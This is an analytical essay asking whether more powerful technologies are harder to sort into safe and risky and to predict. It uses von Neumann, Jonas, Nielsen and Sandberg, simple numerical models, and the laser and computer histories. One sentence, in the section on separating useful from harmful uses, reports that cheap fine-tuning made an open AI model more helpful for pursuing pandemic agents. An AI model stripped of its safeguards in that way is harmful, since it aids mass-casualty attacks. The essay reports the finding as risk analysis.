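# Why more powerful technologies may be harder to assess and predict

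## The claim and its terms

Governments, companies and research funders deciding about a new technology usually want to know early whether it will make people safer or put them at greater risk, and what will happen once it spreads. Several writers on technology and catastrophic risk believe that both questions get harder to answer as technologies get more powerful. A safety engineer can judge a new bicycle brake with some confidence, but few people would claim the same confidence about genetic engineering or artificial intelligence.

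Many policies assume that people can assess a technology and predict its effects. A government that wants to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones has to tell them apart beforehand, and a regulator who demands an impact assessment assumes that somebody can foresee the impact. If both tasks get harder as the stakes rise, these policies will work least well for the most consequential technologies.

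People who hold this view often trace it to John von Neumann (1903–1957), a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, worked on the atomic bomb, and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1955. His own claim was narrower than the ones others have drawn from it.

### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, 1955) begins with geography. On his account, the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and each made the other two more effective. People mostly used the extra speed to run larger operations in the same time, rather than to finish the same jobs sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities and those hardly changed. As a result, economic, political and military units grew.

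From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, that growth had room to continue. Industry spread over new territory and states joined into larger political units, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. Von Neumann calls the room to expand a safety factor. He thought it was nearly gone by the 1950s, since operations that keep growing must eventually reach the size of the earth.

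The problem first appeared in war. By 1940, he writes, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to stand as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. He expected nuclear weapons to make existing nations as unstable in war as Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900. His peacetime example is deliberate climate control. A microscopic layer of coloured matter spread on polar ice would melt the ice by reducing the sunlight it reflects. This would take an investment about as large as the one that built the railways, and action in the Arctic could change the weather in temperate countries. No country could confine such effects to its own territory.

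He attributes the danger to techniques that are themselves useful, or closely related to useful ones, rather than to accidents, human error or any one destructive invention. For example, anyone who learned enough about the atmosphere to protect harvests would also have learned enough to use the weather as a weapon. He writes of technological power as such, "Its danger is intrinsic." Intrinsic risk, in this sense, is risk that comes from what a technology makes possible, whatever its users intend and however well engineers build it.

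He therefore thinks that banning harmful technologies will not work. Useful and harmful techniques are so close that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", and the underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only a halt to all technological progress would be enough. As evidence he cites military secrecy, where officials managed to keep secret science separate from open science for perhaps five years at a time. He guesses that a division of any technical field into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten years, and unlike secrecy, it would have to last to be useful. Because the two kinds of technique are so close, any country that broke a ban would also benefit, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary.

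He turns to prediction only in the closing paragraphs. According to him, experience shows that even smaller technological changes than those he expected have transformed political and social relationships, that nobody can predict these transformations in advance, and that most people's first guesses about them are wrong. He gives no examples. Earlier in the essay, he had made a prediction of his own, that energy might be free within a few decades. Since he sees no cure for progress, he recommends a long run of small, correct decisions, which he says will take patience, flexibility and intelligence.

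The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reads the essay as a general argument about technology, although its concrete worries were mostly nuclear weapons and climate control. He argues that deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it, and that the amount of power matters more than who or what controls it. He applies this to artificial superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Even a perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage if it obeyed a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen also acknowledges evidence that seems to count against his view, which is that over the past four centuries individuals gained a great deal of power while violence between them fell.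 A common explanation is that norms and institutions improved faster than the means of harm. So "intrinsic" danger is best understood as a capacity for harm, and how much harm people suffer depends on much else besides the technology.

### Two claims, and two strengths of each

The claim that more powerful technologies may be harder to assess and predict combines two separate ideas. The sorting claim is that they are harder to classify as safer or riskier, and the prediction claim is that their practical consequences are harder to foresee.

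Assessment and prediction are connected, because a person who cannot foresee what a technology will do is badly placed to judge it. *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) lists the unpredictability of long-term impacts among the obstacles to any ethical assessment of such a revolution. But one can be easy when the other is hard. Anyone can class a new board game as safe, even though nobody can predict whether it will sell. Von Neumann's essay provides the opposite case, climate control. He expected that scientists would soon know enough about the atmosphere to predict the physical results of intervening in it. He still thought it far from obvious whether a general warming or cooling would be good or bad, and for which regions, since either would shift sea levels and rainfall around the world.

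Each claim also has a weaker, absolute version, that the task is hard, while the comparative version is that it gets harder as power grows. Evidence for the absolute version is easy to find but does little to support the comparative one, because if every technology is hard to judge, power doesn't explain the difficulty.

Von Neumann plainly asserts the absolute version of the claim about sorting in his remark about the lions and the lambs. He comes near the comparative version when he writes that the more useful techniques could be, "the more unstabilizing their effects can also be". But that sentence is about the size of the danger, and a bigger danger is not necessarily harder to classify. Suppose a modest technology offers 10 units of benefit and threatens 8 of harm, and assessors typically misjudge the difference by 3. The difference is only 2, so they cannot be sure the technology is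 worth having. A technology a hundred times as powerful would offer 1,000 units of benefit and threaten 800 of harm. If the typical error grew in proportion, to 300, assessors would face a difference of 200, give or take 300. The consequences of a wrong verdict would be a hundred times larger, but the assessors would be no more likely to reach one.

If a technology has benefit *B* and harm *H*, and *σ* is the typical error in estimating *B* − *H*, the chance of getting the sign of *B* − *H* wrong depends on the ratio (*B* − *H*)/*σ*. Multiplying all three quantities by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. The comparative sorting claim therefore holds only if greater power brings benefit and harm closer together relative to their size, or makes the error grow faster than they do. Von Neumann gives no argument that it does either.

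On prediction he states only the absolute version of the claim, and only for political and social effects. He does not write that larger technological changes are more unpredictable than smaller ones, though he may have thought so, and his phrase "even smaller technological changes" could suggest it. His observation could equally be evidence against that comparison, because if most first guesses about small changes are already wrong, guesses about large ones can't be much worse. His confidence about the atmosphere is also evidence against it, since he expected the knowledge that lets people intervene there to let them predict the physical outcome as well.

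The philosopher Hans Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, comes much closer to the comparative versions of both claims. He argues that the effects of human action were once limited to the nearby and the near future, so acting well required little foresight. Modern technology has extended those effects across the planet and into the far future. The effects also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions unlike those its predecessors knew, and past experience is no longer a guide. Knowledge of how to do things now exceeds knowledge of what will follow, which Jonas describes as "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee". He adds that people's power to evaluate and judge has fallen behind as well.

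Jonas's claim is about the gap between how far ahead people can foresee and how long the effects of their actions last. This gap can widen even while forecasting improves. If forecasters once saw five years ahead and now see ten, but the effects of people's actions have lengthened from 20 years to 200, then foresight has doubled while the gap has grown from 15 years to 190. Jonas's claim can therefore be true even if forecasts of powerful technologies are no less accurate than other forecasts.

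### What power consists of

Power, for the purpose of testing these claims, is how much a technology lets its users change. It has three components.

One measure of a technology's power is the size of its effect. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, while the same weight of chemical explosive destroys a building. Another is its range of uses. A computer can keep accounts, steer a missile or forecast the weather, while an adding machine can only do arithmetic. The last is the number of people able to use it. Before printing, a scribe took many months to copy a book, but after Gutenberg, anyone with access to a press could reach thousands of readers. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) notes that an improved form of the process that first mass-produced the Bible was later used to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*.

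These components do not always rise together, and writers who discuss power often have different ones in mind. Von Neumann is mostly concerned with the size of effects relative to the size of the earth. Nielsen worries most about the number of users, and specifically about ordinary individuals and small groups acquiring means of destruction that only states used to have. The philosopher James Moor was thinking of both uses and users. Brey (2012) reports his rule, known as Moor's law, that ethical problems increase as a technological revolution gains social impact, because the technology gains users and applications. Moor's law concerns the number of problems, however, and a larger number means more work but not necessarily harder problems.

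The components may also affect prediction differently. A hydrogen bomb has a very large effect but few uses and few users, and its physical effects are among the easier things about it to calculate. A kitchen knife has a small effect but a fair range of uses and billions of users, and people understand it well. A finding about one component should therefore not be treated as a finding about power in general.

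### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Harder to predict" can describe several conditions. One is risk, which someone faces when throwing a fair die. There are six possible outcomes, each with a probability of one in six. No one can predict a single throw, but a gambler or an insurer can use the odds to make decisions.

A company testing a new drug faces uncertainty. It can list most of the possible results (the drug works, does nothing, or damages the liver), and the record of similar drugs gives a rough idea of how likely each one is, but informed people will disagree about the probabilities. Once trials have included enough patients, the estimates are more precise, and the company's position is much more like that of the gambler, who knows the odds.

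When the first working laser was built in 1960, people were in a state of ignorance about its future. Ignorance here means not knowing the possible outcomes, or not having any informative probabilities for them. Physicists understood how the laser produced its beam, but nobody could have listed all the uses it later acquired, from checkout scanners to eye surgery, so nobody could have assigned probabilities to them. More tests of the beam would not have helped much, because the missing facts were about other inventions and what people would want.

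The prediction claim can therefore mean that power widens the spread of known outcomes, or that it adds outcomes nobody has identified. The second is far more serious for decision-makers, because people can still insure against a wide spread of known outcomes or build in safety margins. The laser also shows that people can know very little about a technology's outcomes even when nobody expects a catastrophe. Making a bomb ten times larger raises the stakes but barely changes the list of possible outcomes, whereas finding ten new trades that can use a device lengthens it. If that pattern is general, a technology's range of uses matters more to the prediction claim than the size of its effects.

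### What would count as evidence

A fair test has to separate power from the things that usually accompany it, most obviously novelty. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that people can often tell whether a current technology raises or lowers risk, as with flame-retardant building materials and improvements in aircraft safety, but that the broad, long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge. He sees this as a problem for differential technology development, the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. It is equally a problem for the sorting claim, because novelty and a long time span might fully explain the difficulty that people attribute to power.

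Another rival explanation is how well people understand the mechanism that causes harm. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, societies have tended to manage risks more effectively when they understand well how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. Airliners are powerful by any ordinary measure, yet engineers understand in detail why they crash.

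People often call a technology powerful because of everything it turned out to do. But if the laser counts as powerful because of its unforeseen uses, then powerful technologies have unforeseen consequences by definition, and no historical case could count against the claim. An assessor therefore has to rate a technology's power by what people knew at the time of the forecast, or at least by something other than the surprises.

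With those precautions, the comparative claims make different predictions from their rivals:

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | At equal novelty and equal knowledge of the mechanism, informed people disagree more about the more powerful technologies, or reverse their verdicts more often | Disagreement is as common over weak technologies, or fades once people understand the mechanism, though power stays the same | A powerful technology has both good and bad uses |
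| Prediction | Forecasts made in advance go wrong more often for the more powerful technologies, or leave out more of what later mattered | Forecasts fail equally often at every level of power, or failures follow the length of the forecast and the newness of the technology | A powerful technology took people by surprise |

Disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard technologies are to sort, since people also disagree out of self-interest or loyalty, but it is still informative when both sides are confident. Nielsen reports hearing some well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces (devices that link a brain directly to a machine) "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Such clashes support the sorting claim only if they are rarer over weaker technologies of the same age.

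Prediction allows a stricter test because people can write forecasts down and score them later. But a score covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. A forecaster in 1960 might have accurately predicted the price and output of lasers over the next decade without mentioning eye surgery. Accuracy on the listed questions measures risk and uncertainty but not ignorance, which shows up as important effects that nobody forecast. A historical test therefore has to count omissions as well as errors.

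## Why useful and harmful uses are hard to separate

Von Neumann said that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones because the sciences behind them are intertwined. Knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual-use. A kitchen knife is also dual-use, so dual use alone doesn't show that useful and harmful uses are harder to separate in more powerful technologies.

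### One body of knowledge, many uses

Nielsen argues that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". His main example is quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, which contributed to much of modern molecular biology, medicine, materials science and semiconductors, and also to nuclear weapons. In his view, people could not have had those benefits without the weapons. He writes that some might give up quantum mechanics to avoid the weapons, but that this is far from a universal position.

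Anyone who knows how a process works can predict the effects of changing part of it, including harmful ones. For example, a virologist who learns how a virus escapes the immune system can design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. The harm can also be unintentional. Nielsen mentions that scientists in the 2000s accidentally engineered a mousepox strain that killed every mouse vaccinated against mousepox. Deeper understanding also tends to apply more widely. A theory of atoms applies to far more materials than a rule of thumb about one alloy, so a single advance can open many good and bad uses at once.

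Even people whose job is to spot harmful uses can miss them. *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg's chapter on steering the order in which technologies arrive, describes the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in the 1960s studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber. But few people at the time would have called a study of radar reflections a powerful technology, so the censors' mistake is evidence that harmful uses can be hard to spot in less powerful technologies too.

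The quantum mechanics example is also weaker than it seems, because the theory is several steps removed from a bomb. A person who has mastered all of it still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. According to Sandberg, governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the raw materials, processes and key components because the engineering is demanding. Von Neumann was right that the useful and harmful parts of science are hard to separate, but equipment can be easier to separate, and governments were able to limit the spread of the bomb without giving up semiconductors.

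Treaties have sometimes separated the harmful uses of a technology from the useful ones. A 1995 United Nations protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people but still allows laser eye surgery. Sandberg reports that the protocol has wide support, although armies have developed weapons that dazzle people, which may partly get around it. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile modification of the environment, including the use of weather as a weapon, which was von Neumann's own example. He expected any division of a technical field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years, and the convention has lasted longer than that. This is weak evidence against him, because nobody has yet made weather modification work well enough to be militarily useful, so the ban is easy to keep.

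Sandberg finds that in such cases, bans can hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. These conditions largely concern how many people can make or use the technology, not the size of its effect. An AI developer can similarly release one model with two levels of safeguards, which gives some users more access than others but removes no knowledge from the model. Nielsen doubts that safeguards on AI models will last, citing the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

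### When more power changes the verdict

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows which parts of power matter here. Suppose a technology has power *p*. Each unit of power yields benefit *b* in good hands and harm *h* in bad hands, and a share *q* of its use is bad. Its net value is then

*V* = *p*[(1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*]

With *b* = 1 and *h* = 9, the expression in brackets is 1 − 10*q*, so the technology does more harm than good whenever *q* exceeds 0.1. (In general, the threshold is *b*/(*b* + *h*).) An assessor who thinks *q* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2 should therefore put the chance of net harm at two in three. The threshold doesn't depend on *p*, so, as before, more power alone makes the net benefit or harm larger without changing the chance of either.

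Sorting could still get harder if power brings more users. Suppose a hundred licensed laboratories use a technology, and inspectors know that about 2% of the use is bad. That is well below the threshold of 10%, so the technology is worth having. A cheaper version then reaches 10,000 unvetted people, and the best estimate is that between 2% and 20% of their use is bad. The assessor can no longer tell which side of the threshold the technology is on, even though its effects haven't changed.

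In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), safety depends on who has access to new capabilities. Small organisations have only the capabilities that large ones had *T* years earlier, so if science grows at a rate *g* each year, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*T*. The model compares the defensive capabilities of large organisations with the offensive capabilities of small ones, so faster science improves the ratio of defence to offence by widening the lead. If the delay is 20 years and science produces both kinds of capability in equal measure, the ratio is about 1.5 when science grows by 2% a year and about 2.2 when it grows by 4%.

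If AI then gives small organisations half of the capabilities they would otherwise have had to wait for, the two ratios fall to about 1.2 and 1.4. If it gives them all of those capabilities, both ratios are 1 however fast science advances, so faster science no longer helps. These results depend on the danger coming from small organisations. Von Neumann was mostly afraid of states, and a lead held by large organisations is not reassuring if they are the attackers.

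Having more developers causes a separate problem, which Sandberg calls the unilateralist's curse. If any one actor can take a step with global consequences, such as releasing a new organism, the actor who misjudges it most may decide for everyone. Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful organism safe and releasing it, independently of the others. The chance of a release is then 5% with one laboratory, 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100, even though the organism is no harder for each laboratory to judge.

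Extra uses can also make an assessment less reliable, because each use has its own threshold. Suppose a technology has the use described above, with *b* = 1 and *h* = 9, and 5% of its use is bad. At power 1 it is worth 0.5. Someone then finds another use with the same benefit but a harm of 99. If 5% of that use is also bad, it is worth −4, which brings the technology's total worth to −3.5. An assessor who knew only about the original use would have approved the technology.

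Having more uses does not always make it harder to tell whether a technology's net value is positive or negative. Suppose each use has an expected net value of 1, and assessors typically misjudge it by 3. With one use, they have more than a one in three chance of getting the sign wrong (if their errors follow a bell curve). With a hundred such uses, the expected total is 100, but if the errors are independent they partly cancel and the typical error is only 30, so assessors are very unlikely to get the sign wrong. The sign is harder to judge when one harmful use outweighs all the others, or when the same mistake, perhaps about how many people are malicious, affects every use.

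The model also assumes that benefits keep growing in proportion to power. Clancy's *when technology goes bad* describes work by the economist Charles Jones in which they don't, because extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. In one of Jones's scenarios, AI raises growth in income per person from 2% to 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If the value of extra wealth falls quickly enough, people eventually become rich enough to prefer stopping growth, but if it falls slowly, they may always accept the risk.

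The simple model gives a similar effect if the benefit grows only with the square root of *p* while the harm still grows with *p*. With 5% bad use, the technology is worth 0.5 at power 1, about 0.1 at power 4 and −1.2 at power 9, so greater power turns a good technology into a bad one. But the sign is hard to determine only near the point where benefit and harm are equal, so more power can make the verdict worse without making it more uncertain. At power 100, no careful assessor would doubt that the technology does more harm than good.

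### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks, requires people to sort technologies by whether they are dangerous or beneficial. As Nielsen quotes Bostrom's definition, the strategy is to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

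Some of Bostrom's choices of what to accelerate now look surprising. He listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and would reduce a wide range of other dangers. His main example of such a danger was nanotechnology, because he feared microscopic machines that copy themselves. He expected superintelligence to shorten the dangerous period between the invention of these machines and the arrival of adequate defences, but thought that building nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also saw a strong initial case for pursuing surveillance vigorously, since it would make necessary rules easier to enforce.

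Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and that surveillance will by default increase risk because it is also a tool of tyranny. He suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing most. In 2002, many of them worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. Nielsen is not entirely sure of his own view, and has come to think it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing protective technologies.

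*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues for delaying advanced AI. It distinguishes state risk, which lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which they face once, when making a transition. Advanced AI probably carries the largest step risk, so another year of safety research before it arrives could reduce the total risk, even if nobody can delay the other dangerous technologies. A delay of centuries would probably be unwise, because safety research would bring diminishing returns while somebody might still build something like self-replicating nanotechnology. Bostrom's ordering differs from the paper's mainly over the relative size of the risks and how much a delay would help, rather than over what superintelligence could do.

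*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists surveillance as a possible way to prevent harm in a world with broad access to advanced AI. How to design such surveillance with minimal risk of abuse is, according to the paper, an open research question.

Nielsen gives five more examples of technologies that people can class either way:

| Technology | How it could reduce risk | How it could increase risk |
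|---|---|---|
| Second-strike nuclear forces, which can retaliate after a nuclear attack | They deter other countries from ever using nuclear weapons | They let one country devastate another, and it may be able to use them to strike first |
| Missile shields, such as Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme | They stop incoming missiles | A country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack |
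| Brain–computer interfaces | They might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with superintelligent AI | Companies or governments could use them to influence or dominate individuals |
| Vaccines | They protect people from disease | An attacker could withhold them from a group, or release a disease to which its own side is immune |
| Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate | It might limit climate change | It might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it |

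Some of these cases are stronger than others. Nielsen himself thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. He presents Bostrom as treating geoengineering as obviously offensive, but in the passage he quotes from a 2019 paper, Bostrom only warns against forms that would let "random individuals" drastically alter the climate on their own. Somebody could accept that warning and still support an internationally controlled programme. Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify who could use the technology.

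The two nuclear cases are different, because the physical effects are clear and nuclear weapons are easy to classify as destructive. People disagree about how a rival government would respond to a missile shield or a retaliatory force, and better knowledge of missiles won't settle that disagreement. Very weak technologies present the same difficulty. A wooden shield protects the soldier who carries it, but it also lets him advance under arrow fire.

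The five cases are therefore limited evidence for the comparative sorting claim, especially because Nielsen did not compare them with weaker technologies of similar age. Vaccines have enormous effects but cause little disagreement among the people he has in mind. Brain–computer interfaces cause a great deal of disagreement, although nobody yet knows how powerful they will be. Bostrom's siding with different people on superintelligence fits the claim better, because superintelligence is perhaps the most powerful technology anyone has proposed. But it is also among the newest, and the people judging it in 2002 had no example to study.

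### Judging technologies by their effect on other technologies

If "is this technology safe?" has no clear answer, it may help to ask whether it reduces the risk from some particular other technology. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, a paper that Sandberg co-wrote, take this approach. They start from technologies that increase risk, either because they do gradual harm or because they could cause a catastrophe. Sandbrink and colleagues then define three groups that can reduce it:

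- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's examples include carbon capture at fossil-fuel power stations, and the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying its source. Sandberg gives seat belts and airbags as examples, though a car maker might reasonably say that they modify the car.
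- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power can do for fossil fuels.

This makes some decisions much easier. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all current encryption. Encryption that can withstand them would clearly help, and we can see this without working out their overall effect on the world. Sandberg argues that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but disagree less about what would make it safer.

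The approach still leaves hard cases. A missile shield counts as a defensive technology because it reduces the risk from missiles without altering them, but the objection that it could encourage a first strike remains just as strong. A full assessment would also have to cover whose risk the shield reduces and how others will react.

Substitutes can go wrong too. Refrigerator makers replaced poisonous ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer for the household. Nielsen describes this as the market working well to reduce a risk, though not eliminate it. CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, and their replacements are now among Sandberg's examples of good substitutes. A refrigerant was hardly a powerful technology by the standards of 1930, so this case supports the view that all technologies are hard to sort into useful and harmful, rather than that powerful ones are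 harder.

Supporters of the policy admit that it depends on foresight. Sandberg thinks it is easier to anticipate whether a technology will be good or bad when the risk comes from its defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible is an example of the first case, because the danger is the purpose of the experiment. He expects the policy to work less well when a technology acts through long chains of indirect effects, or when it is general-purpose, meaning that it is used across many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. This is a reason to think that sorting gets harder as the range of uses grows, but not a reason to think that it gets harder as effects get larger.

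The claims for the policy have also become more modest. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation, while the revised one calls it "one lens" for suggesting options that then need wider assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), uses a new name for the policy. All three versions say that the policy requires being able to anticipate or identify impacts, and that this is sometimes possible.

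Even if people can correctly separate useful technologies from harmful ones, the useful ones may not provide enough protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses pessimism about relying on defensive technologies because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds of weapon, and an independent 90% chance of developing an adequate defence against each, the chance of being protected against all five would be only about 59%.

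### Whether the category exists at all

A more radical reply is that no technology inherently creates risk or safety. On this view, people make technology safe when safety is their goal, and they tend to create risk as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as speed or abundance. Most risky technologies are also valuable, so the sensible response is to develop them and make them safe, and only rarely to hold them back.

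In the simple model, *b*, *h* and *q* are then partly matters of choice. Better locks reduce the share of bad use, and better containment reduces the harm. *Beyond Defensive Technology* goes further and asks whether people could build technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence. Nielsen similarly expects the effects of brain–computer interfaces to depend on who owns them, how secure they are and whether open versions exist.

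This reply explains why well-informed experts can disagree about the same device, since they may be imagining different versions of it. It is less useful to a funder who has to choose between two projects before anyone has designed either. Technologies also still differ in how much effort it takes to make them safe. A solar panel takes much less than a lethal virus, and that difference is most of what people mean when they call the virus dangerous.

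When a technology's value depends on later choices, it may be better not to insist on judging it at the start. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses limits on how fast a technology can scale up, which give people time to learn whether it is good or bad. In an extension of its model, a bad technology can become good as people develop remedies such as vaccines, safety research or new legal rules. This happens no faster, and sometimes more slowly, at larger scales, because harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is widespread. A regulator who scales a technology up slowly therefore doesn't need to judge correctly in advance whether it is good or bad, although this only helps if the early stages reveal something about the later ones.

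### How the balance of offence and defence shifts with scale

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives reasons to think that harm and benefit often don't grow together. If they don't, larger effects can change the verdict, which they never do in the simple model. The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Critics have complained that it has no agreed definition and can't be measured. In response, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

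Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attacker and defender both invest more, and they let this ratio change with the level of investment. People often treat it as fixed for a given era, which would mean that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defence needs $6 million to beat $2 million.

One of their models covers software flaws. A program contains *N* flaws, the attacker spends effort *A* looking for them, and the defender spends effort *D*. Each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can only exploit flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side spends more than *N*, the expected number of exploitable flaws is

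*S* = *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding the 10 flaws in a program. With one unit of effort each, the attacker can expect 0.9 exploitable flaws. This rises to 1.6 with two units each and 2.5 with five, then falls to 1.6 with eight and zero with ten. More effort helps the attacker at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high levels of effort the defender finds nearly all of them.

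Their model of a ground invasion behaves in much the same way. The attacker can concentrate its forces anywhere along a border, while the defender has to spread out because it doesn't know where the attack will come. Suppose the border has 10 points, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at each point. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there. When each side has one unit in total, 0.8 units break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units break through. With five units each, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't fit more than one.

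Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. First, full defence at any one point stops an attack there. Second, a defender who invests enough can fully defend every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap. Fourth, the success of the whole attack depends on getting through somewhere.

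Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about full coverage. Suppose each defensive missile has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship. The attacker can expect one hit if both sides fire 10 missiles, and ten if both fire 100. Defenders can't fill the sky with missiles to stop every attack, because the missiles would interfere with one another. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

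Unlike the simple model, these models give some support to the comparative sorting claim. A better tool for finding software flaws acts like extra effort on both sides, so the same tool can favour attackers while it is weak and defenders once it is strong. An assessor who doesn't know how many flaws exist may be unable to tell which side the tool favours. Suppose a new tool raises the effort on each side from three units to five. The number of flaws that attackers can exploit then rises from 2.1 to 2.5 in a program with 10 flaws, but falls from 1.5 to about 0.8 in a program with 6.

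However, the difficulty eventually falls as tools for finding software flaws become more powerful. Very weak tools favour the attacker and very strong ones favour the defender, so the effect is least certain in between. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that tools able to find a large majority of flaws, faster than programmers introduce new ones, would decisively favour defence. They are less sure about the short term, because automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders even at low levels of effort. Missiles have no such turning point, because more missiles on both sides help the attacker.

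Knowing whether a technology favours attackers or defenders may not be enough to tell whether it is harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and any wars are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper, and the states are somewhat better off than under a moderate advantage. To judge whether a new weapon that favours attackers is harmful, an assessor would therefore also need to know how large the attackers' advantage already was.

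## Why the uses of general technologies are hard to foresee

An assessor can weigh only the uses somebody has thought of. In the calculations so far, the list of uses is known, and the only uncertainty is how much good or harm each one does. People have often had no such list for technologies with a wide range of uses, even after the technology worked.

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argues that much uncertainty remains after somebody has built a working device. People stop asking whether the device will work and start asking what it is for, and he thinks they are then often closer to ignorance than to ordinary uncertainty. Rosenberg is replying to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who encouraged the view that a working device ends most of the uncertainty. In Schumpeter's account, the first innovator settles the big questions and "mere imitators"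 follow.

### From a working device to its uses

The uses of a new technology are hard to foresee partly because people first meet it in its worst form. Before 1950, the prevailing view was that a few computers could probably satisfy world demand, and the president of IBM, Thomas Watson Sr., rejected the idea of a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson was not far wrong about the machines of the time. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. Watson did not foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become.

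Experts can misjudge a technology because they get a single number wrong. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Later improvements to a technology can also matter more than the original invention. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), cite a study of four new oil-refining processes in which later improvements cut costs by considerably more each year than introducing the processes had.

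Some inventions also have properties that nobody yet knows how to use. The maker of a better lamp knows who will buy it, because people already buy lamps, but the laser was not an obvious substitute for anything. Its uses were hard to foresee even though Einstein had worked out the underlying physics in 1916, more than 40 years before anyone built a laser.

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system, employed some of the people best placed to see what the laser could do for telephones. Yet its patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent on it. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled them explaining that light waves had never been important to communications.

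The lawyers were right about the past, and a laser was of little use to a telephone company without optical fibre, the thin strands of glass that carry light. Fibre existed in the early 1960s, but not in a form that could carry telephone calls, and its first significant use was in instruments that let doctors see inside the body. As late as 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg calls excellent did not discuss fibre.

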